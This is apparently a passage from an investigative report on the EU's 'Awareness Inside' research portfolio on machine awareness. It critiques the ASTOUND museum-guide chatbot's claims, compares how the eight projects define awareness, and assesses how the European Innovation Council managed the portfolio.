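3. The software retrieves information about the work, which the team collected from museum websites and audio guides.
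4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the reply, while a separate model screens for unsafe content.

The demo is a commercial language model, Gemini, with retrieval and a user profile. Guragain and colleagues call attention schema theory a "guiding cognitive framework" and write that they did not attempt to simulate full attentional control or self-awareness. Adapting to shifts in a visitor's attention in real time remained a problem for future research. The researchers could not have inserted a module like ASAC into Gemini, because Google does not give outside developers access to the model's attention layers. CORDIS nevertheless lists the demo as an "AST-chatbot".

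ASTOUND said on its website that it expected to prove that an attention schema would improve personalisation and user engagement. The guide does personalise its answers, but it uses a form to do this, which doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

In *ASSIST*, Ramos-Varela, Guragain and colleagues present the same guide as a group of cooperating software agents and make larger claims for it. They write in the abstract that an evaluation with 30 participants showed a better visitor experience and better retention of knowledge, and that the guide identified artworks with 92% accuracy. The body of the paper does not support these claims. The 30 participants attended a focus group in June 2025, where they watched a presentation and videos of the prototype and then gave their opinions. Ten of them were "project experts", and most of the rest worked for museums and heritage sites. The paper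 describes no test of what the participants remembered, and the accuracy column in its results table is blank. It also states that the guide had not yet reached real users.

The focus group still has some value as market research. The museum professionals liked the automatic labelling of details in paintings, which would save curators work, and considered safety filters essential. The team consulted 35 museum professionals across Europe and generated more than 6,000 artificial dialogues, according to CORDIS's *Aware Systems for Smart Interactive muSeums and arT*. The team concluded that the guide still needed large-scale trials in real museums.

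### What the researchers published

In June 2026, CORDIS listed 50 publications for ASTOUND. Sorted by title, with some borderline cases, they divide as follows.

| Subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| Dialogue systems and their evaluation | 14 |
| Images, video, sound and smell | 7 |
| Emotion recognition and social perception | 6 |
| Chatbots and dialogues about art | 6 |
| Ethics, bias, law and philosophy of AI | 6 |
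| Sign language and hand poses | 5 |
| Detection of Parkinson's disease | 3 |
| Awareness, theory of mind and attention schemas | 3 |

Only the title of Liu and colleagues' study mentions an attention schema, and no title contains the word "consciousness". Titles are a rough guide to the papers' content, though, since the museum papers discuss attention schema theory at some length.

Some of the more surprising subjects are also loosely linked to the original plan. In the first year, the team proposed using motion sensors and analysing several kinds of signal to understand how people interact with chatbots, and the papers on Parkinson's disease use the same type of sensor. But it is hard to see how detecting Parkinson's disease or matching smells to pictures helped the project move towards a conscious chatbot.

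### A breakthrough?

On its page about the project, the European Innovation Council credits ASTOUND with "a breakthrough in cognitive robotics and conversational AI technology". Neither prototype is a robot, and no published results show that either outperforms an ordinary chatbot. Parts of the page use "we" for the project team, which makes it closer to a testimonial than to an evaluation.

ASTOUND's original objective on CORDIS was to "establish consciousness in machines", but the later CORDIS description of DIALOGIC presents ASTOUND as the project that delivered a platform for analysing and transforming complex documents.

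A more modest defence of the applied work is convincing. The EIC created Pathfinder to fund risky research and gave its programme managers the power to redirect projects. Building the chatbot as planned in 2021 would have made little sense once ChatGPT existed. People need help with insurance contracts, and other researchers can use ASTOUND's dialogue evaluation methods and sign language data whether or not Graziano is right about consciousness.

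However, ChatGPT was a reason to abandon the old chatbot design but not the experiment. Better language models allowed a more demanding test of whether an attention schema adds anything. The researchers were already running a suitable model, LLaMA2, in late 2023, and they could have altered its attention layers because Meta had published its weights. The EIC would have learned more about its original question from even a negative result than from either prototype.

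## What did the other seven projects mean by awareness, and how were the eight managed?

The other seven projects used "awareness" to mean different things, including a robot's ability to recognise that its own plan may be wrong, a building's ability to detect how its occupants feel, and a computer's ability to recognise the values behind a medical decision. Five of the seven experiment mainly with robots or self-driving vehicles. The grants shown for EMERGE and VALAWAI are later figures, and the others are the amounts the EIC recommended in 2022.

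| Project | Coordinator | Grant (€ million) | What awareness means | Test bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVAA | Radboud University, later an institution in Elche, Spain | 3.96 | An inner virtual world that combines perception, memory and inferences about what is hidden | Foraging robots, social robots, computer games, a health coach |
| EMERGE | University of Pisa | 2.8 | A group's representation of its shared existence, surroundings and goals | Soft robots, robot swarms, robots that work beside people |
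| METATOOL | Universidad Politécnica de Madrid | 3.99 | Understanding one's own sensory signals in real time, including how uncertain they are | Robots that choose and invent tools |
| SUSTAIN | Aalto University | 2.55 | Self-monitoring by a network of devices | Smart buildings |
| SymAware | Newcastle University, later an institution in Munich | 3.98 | An agent's grasp of its situation, of others' intentions, and of uncertainty and risk | City drone traffic, self-driving vehicles |
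| SYMBIOTIK | University of Luxembourg | 3.99 | A latent property of a well-organised system, with a strong social side | Data displays for urgent decisions and for training novices |
| VALAWAI | Spanish National Research Council | 3.93 | Representing a situation, and the values at stake in it, so as to reason and explain | Hospitals, social media, social robots |

Two coordinators have changed since the selection. CORDIS's *Mathematical modeling, analysis and design of safe multi-agent systems* lists an address in Munich for SymAware's coordinator, which is probably the Max Planck Society, as it is based there and employs two of the project's researchers. CORDIS's *Awareness engineering to deal with the “invisible”* now lists an address in Elche for CAVAA's coordinator, which is probably Universidad Miguel Hernández.

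The European Innovation Council lists VALAWAI's final grant at only €627 below the recommended sum. EMERGE's grant fell from €3.64 million to €2.8 million, according to *EMERGE Consortium awarded grant by European Innovation Council to investigate new framework* (2023), a consortium press release reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy. It probably fell because the British government's research funder supports EMERGE's partner in Bristol. This drop accounts for about a third of the gap between the portfolio's recommended grants and its current budget.

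### CAVAA: inferring what is hidden

CAVAA's researchers think that awareness evolved to deal with hidden states, things an animal has to act on but cannot see. For an animal looking for food, these include what lies behind a rock and whether a rival is about to attack. The researchers also count other agents' intentions, social norms and possible futures as hidden states.

Their architecture has three layers, which CORDIS's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture*, a progress report to March 2025, describes:

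- The reactive layer imitates the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and body temperature, and keeps the agent's basic needs in balance.
- The adaptive layer builds a map of the surroundings that takes in the agent itself and what it is motivated to seek.
- The contextual layer remembers sequences of events and reuses the successful ones, so that the agent learns from fewer attempts.

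Another component simulates events that are not happening. The team based it on replay in the hippocampus. When a rat rests after running down a path, brain cells there fire again in the same order as they did during the run. The component reproduces a wide range of findings about replay, and the team has built it into the architecture.

The researchers trained the mapping component in a warehouse environment and report that they benchmarked all three layers. They give no scores, so it is unclear how much better an agent performs with the architecture than without it.

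CAVAA's definition also covers more than its engineering does. In the joint paper, the team calls awareness the "acuity of experience of the conscious scene", or how sharply one experiences things. But a robot could infer that a shelf is behind a wall and plan a route around the shelf without experiencing anything.

### EMERGE: awareness in a group

EMERGE's researchers want simple machines to coordinate without a central computer or a common language. Engineers usually coordinate a group of robots through a central computer, which collects their data and sends out commands. This works in situations the programmers foresaw.

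They begin with a single machine, which they say has "dimensional awareness" if it can adapt to and reflect some quantity, such as its distance from others, its confidence in a decision or its remaining energy. CORDIS's *Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*, the project's report to March 2025, describes this as distinct from consciousness. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs down, and displays the charge, seems to meet this definition. Such a broad definition makes awareness easier to measure, but "aware" then means much less than the EIC's call suggested when it asserted that no truly aware artificial system yet existed.

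Awareness in the group is the harder part. Suppose a soft robotic arm has three segments, and each senses only its own bend of 20 degrees. The tip points 60 degrees away from the base, but no segment has that information. An engineer could program each segment to pass a running total to the next, but EMERGE's researchers want such group-level information to arise from how the parts influence each other, without anyone writing the rule. They build with small dynamical systems, which are sets of equations whose state depends on current inputs and on what happened before. By March 2025 they had more than 30 types of unit and connector, and had demonstrated their methods on swarms moving goods, on soft robots and on robots that handle objects beside people.

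The team also ran experiments on ethical risks with over 3,000 people, studying their tendency to exploit AI systems and whom they hold responsible when AI is involved. These findings qualify the EIC's argument about trust, since people who accept a machine as a partner may still take advantage of it. The researchers used the results to write guidelines on trust, transparency and robustness.

The progress report has no figures comparing a swarm that has collaborative awareness with an otherwise similar one that lacks it. The report stops eighteen months before the project's end, so such a comparison may exist by now. AIODP's *Emergent Awareness from Minimal Collectives* gives the end date as 30 September 2026.

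### VALAWAI: values a machine can point to

Developers can train a chatbot not to insult people without giving it any explicit record of why insults are wrong. VALAWAI's researchers would call such a system aligned with a value but not aware of it. Their example of awareness is a firefighter who knows the layout of a burning building, what is on fire and who is inside. The firefighter uses this knowledge to choose what to do and can explain the choice afterwards. A value-aware program should be able to use knowledge of values in the same way, to choose an action and explain it.

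The researchers distinguish values, such as not harming others, from norms, which are the rules of behaviour a group adopts to serve its values. A hospital's protocol for end-of-life decisions is a set of norms. The project's toolbox represents both and links them to particular situations. Programs built with it could warn users who break a norm, check whether a norm serves the value behind it, or justify a recommendation.

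During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals did not have enough ventilators for the patients who needed them. A value-aware program might represent the aims of saving the most lives and treating patients equally, and show doctors which of these each choice would serve. It would not settle which aim should take priority, which is the hard part of the decision. Luc Steels, the AI researcher who wrote VALAWAI's proposal, stresses that the tools are not meant to replace doctors. He was speaking in DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, an interview on a site that promotes EIC projects.

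The team wants to use the toolbox to moderate social media and help its users protect themselves from manipulation. The toolbox is also meant to keep the behaviour of companion robots for older people within accepted norms.

According to CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, VALAWAI's architecture is inspired by a theory of consciousness called the global neuronal workspace. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. If the theory is right and the imitation is close enough, VALAWAI raises the same question as ASTOUND about whether its system experiences anything.

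DeepSync reports that hospitals already use VALAWAI prototypes to support decisions, and that a robot installation at the 2025 Venice Biennale engaged hundreds of thousands of visitors. The visitor count measures publicity. The interview gives no evidence that doctors decide better or can explain their decisions better, which would be more informative about value-awareness.

### The other four

**METATOOL** takes inspiration from the invention of stone tools about three million years ago. Its robots are supposed to keep track of how well a task is going and how confident they are. A robot might estimate that two sticks are equally likely to reach an object, but be confident in its estimate only for the stick it has used many times. It would learn more by trying the other one. The team models such choices with active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts both to reach its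 goals and to reduce its uncertainty.

**SUSTAIN** treats the sensors and processors in a building as a "connected superorganism". Its goal is "C2 consciousness", which in a scheme by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues means that a system monitors itself. By 2024 the team had built a low-power processor and ways for devices to learn together, and had tried running the devices on indoor light. The building is also supposed to sense the mood of the people in it. Since February 2025 EU law has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work, so a commercial version for offices could face legal problems.

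In **SymAware**, awareness is closest to what pilots call situational awareness. Each drone or car keeps estimates of the current state of things, what others intend, how uncertain it is and what could go wrong. The team writes these in formal logic so engineers can check whether a group of machines will behave safely.

**SYMBIOTIK** concerns data-filled screens, such as those in an emergency command centre, which should adapt to the user's situation and emotions. CORDIS's *Innovative information visualisation system for critical decisions* lists two tests, one with people making critical decisions and one with novices becoming experts. SYMBIOTIK's awareness belongs partly to the relationship between user and machine, so it is hard to compare with the awareness of a robot working alone.

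### Did a common definition follow?

Della Santina and colleagues, 31 researchers from all eight projects, wrote that the projects' views of how awareness relates to consciousness ranged from "direct opposition", in EMERGE, to something close to a synonym of hard consciousness (subjective experience), in ASTOUND.

The projects at both ends of that range have been described in ways that don't quite fit their places in it. ASTOUND's working definition requires only that an agent predict and report on attention, which is far from requiring experience, yet four of its members signed the comparison. At the other end, EMERGE's coordinator, Davide Bacciu, who also co-wrote the joint paper, said in the January 2023 press release that the project aimed to give artificial agents "self-consciousness" and a sense of belonging to a group. The team may have changed its mind, or the press release may have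 been imprecise.

The teams also disagreed about what has awareness and what it is awareness of. A delivery drone that tracks nearby aircraft, guesses where they are going and estimates the risk of a collision is aware by SymAware's definition. It would also need to represent values to meet VALAWAI's definition, for instance that flying low over a hospital disturbs patients. It would need a model of its own attention to meet ASTOUND's. No drone flying alone can have EMERGE's collaborative awareness.

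Della Santina and colleagues hoped their paper would be a step towards a common framework. EMERGE now divides awareness into temporal, spatial, metacognitive, agentive and self-related dimensions, and SymAware uses a partly similar list. CORDIS lists a 2025 paper from CAVAA, *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, which also takes a "multidimensional" approach. Researchers in several of the projects seem to prefer a profile of awareness to a single score, but they do not use the same dimensions.

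The projects do not appear to have produced a common measure either. EMERGE has a preliminary framework for measuring single dimensions of awareness, and CAVAA reports new standardised measures for animals and machines. Neither team's progress report mentions trying its measure on another project's system, which would be the obvious way to check whether the two measures agree. CAVAA's measures are "aligned with human subjective evaluations". If this means they match people's impressions of how aware a machine is, a machine that imitates awareness well could score highly.

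### How the EIC ran the portfolio

Funders usually pick projects on their merits and let them run, as Research Professional News pointed out when it reported on the EIC's plans for the 2021 challenges. The EIC's programme managers were supposed to do more, but Awareness Inside had only an acting manager when the EIC set the theme, and another acting manager, Roumen Borissov, when the first common plan appeared. EIC slides list Borissov as an official of EISMEA, the EU agency that runs the EIC's grants.

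The projects held their first open meeting in Kraków on 1 October 2023, a year after the portfolio started. According to the programme in ECAI 2023's *Workshops Proceedings*, anyone interested could come to see early results and "debate the meaning of awareness". METATOOL's researchers presented a theory of awareness at another joint session in Rome in February 2024.

The strategic plan came out between these meetings, on 23 November 2023 according to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder portfolio strategic plans*. It was the only one of the five plans for the 2021 challenges with an acting manager, who drew it up with two project officers and a steering committee for the portfolio. They based it on collaborations that the projects had agreed among themselves. Vanderhulst's *EIC Programme Managers publish five Pathfinder Challenge strategic plans* describes such plans as "dynamic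 documents" that set common objectives, particularly to fill gaps, and include rules for carrying out the work.

According to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Programme Managers unveil strategic plans for the first Pathfinder challenge portfolios* (2023), the joint activities covered technology, the path from research to products, communication and ethics. They also included regulation, surveys of possible markets, advice on intellectual property and training. The EIC used this description for all five portfolios, from hydrogen to brain implants, so it reveals little about what the awareness projects planned to do together on ethics.

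Most of the visible ethical work took place within individual projects. Besides EMERGE's experiments, CAVAA has a team at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, and it held a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2025 on AI awareness and privacy. The European Innovation Council had wanted the projects to work together on ethics because, according to the call text on CORDIS, new concepts of awareness might change how people see their relation to other species and to technology.

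Hedi Karray, the EIC's programme manager for artificial intelligence, later took over the portfolio. DeepSync's *The Mind of Machines* (2025) gives the agenda of a two-hour online workshop that Karray organised on 10 April 2025. Carles Sierra of VALAWAI spoke about machine consciousness, and Ana Tanevska, who had worked on SymAware's architecture, had 20 minutes on ethics. An investor had another 20 minutes on business opportunities. Researchers from METATOOL and SYMBIOTIK joined the closing panel. Nobody from ASTOUND was on the agenda, although it was the project most openly concerned with consciousness.

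The European Innovation Council also lists an activity report for the portfolio's second year, which ended in September 2024. On the same page, it says the portfolio's mission is to strengthen Europe's position "in the race for future Generative AI" by exploring whether such systems could have some or all of the functions associated with consciousness or awareness.

This is narrower than the call, which asked for a concept that would apply to any sufficiently complex system. It is also more careful, because it refers to functions and not to a truly aware machine. But it fits few of the projects. ASTOUND works with language models, and VALAWAI deals with some of the harm these models cause on social media, but the projects on drone traffic, soft robots and building sensors have little to do with generative AI. The EIC seems to have rewritten the portfolio's purpose to suit what had become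 important since 2021, though it could not change most of what it had already funded.

### Was active management a help?

Steels complained to DeepSync that most of his time went into documents, negotiation and evaluation. He said that new things happen in AI almost every week and that proposals can be out of date before the money arrives. Steels also handled communication across the portfolio, so he knew both the shared work and his own project.

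The EIC justifies its approach by arguing that European institutions do excellent research but lose momentum when they try to turn it into products. Its managers' job is to spot connections between early research and possible markets. Active management should also help when a field changes suddenly, as the European Innovation Council page on ASTOUND suggests it did.

The dates mostly support Steels. Applicants submitted their proposals in October 2021, and the common plan appeared just over two years later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between. A manager can change a project's objectives, which can repair some of the damage but doesn't shorten the wait. Every common plan and yearly update also adds paperwork.

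A deeper disagreement concerns what the money was for. According to DeepSync's account of the interview, short-term funding pushes researchers towards immediate applications and away from foundational questions. The EIC sees pushing projects towards applications as a large part of a manager's job. ASTOUND's change of direction shows how that push can draw a project away from its original research question.

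### Does DeepRAP continue the theme?

The EIC's next AI challenge under Karray is DeepRAP, short for "Deep Reasoning, Abstraction & Planning", which closed to applications on 28 October 2026. It continues Awareness Inside's interest in machines modelled on the human mind, but the call summary in CORDIS's *DeepRAP* does not mention awareness or consciousness. The summary describes the goal as AI that is better at reasoning, forming abstract concepts and planning.

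The rules for the new portfolio are much stricter about collaboration. In *EIC Pathfinder Challenge DeepRAP*, a presentation for British applicants, Griffin (2025) explains that the winners must create a shared benchmark, with common tasks and an open evaluation platform. They are also supposed to agree on technical standards and run joint pilots, and one of their four working groups will deal with regulation, ethics and trustworthiness. Griffin warns that even a highly ranked proposal will fail if it has nothing in common with the others.

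Awareness Inside lacked a shared benchmark. Griffin does not say whether the EIC drew this lesson from the earlier portfolio, and reasoning and planning are in any case easier to test than awareness.

DeepRAP still has Steels's other problem. Its call text describes generative AI as able to solve "some mathematical problems" but often unreliable at logic and long-term planning. By the time applications closed, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and the first DeepRAP projects had not started.
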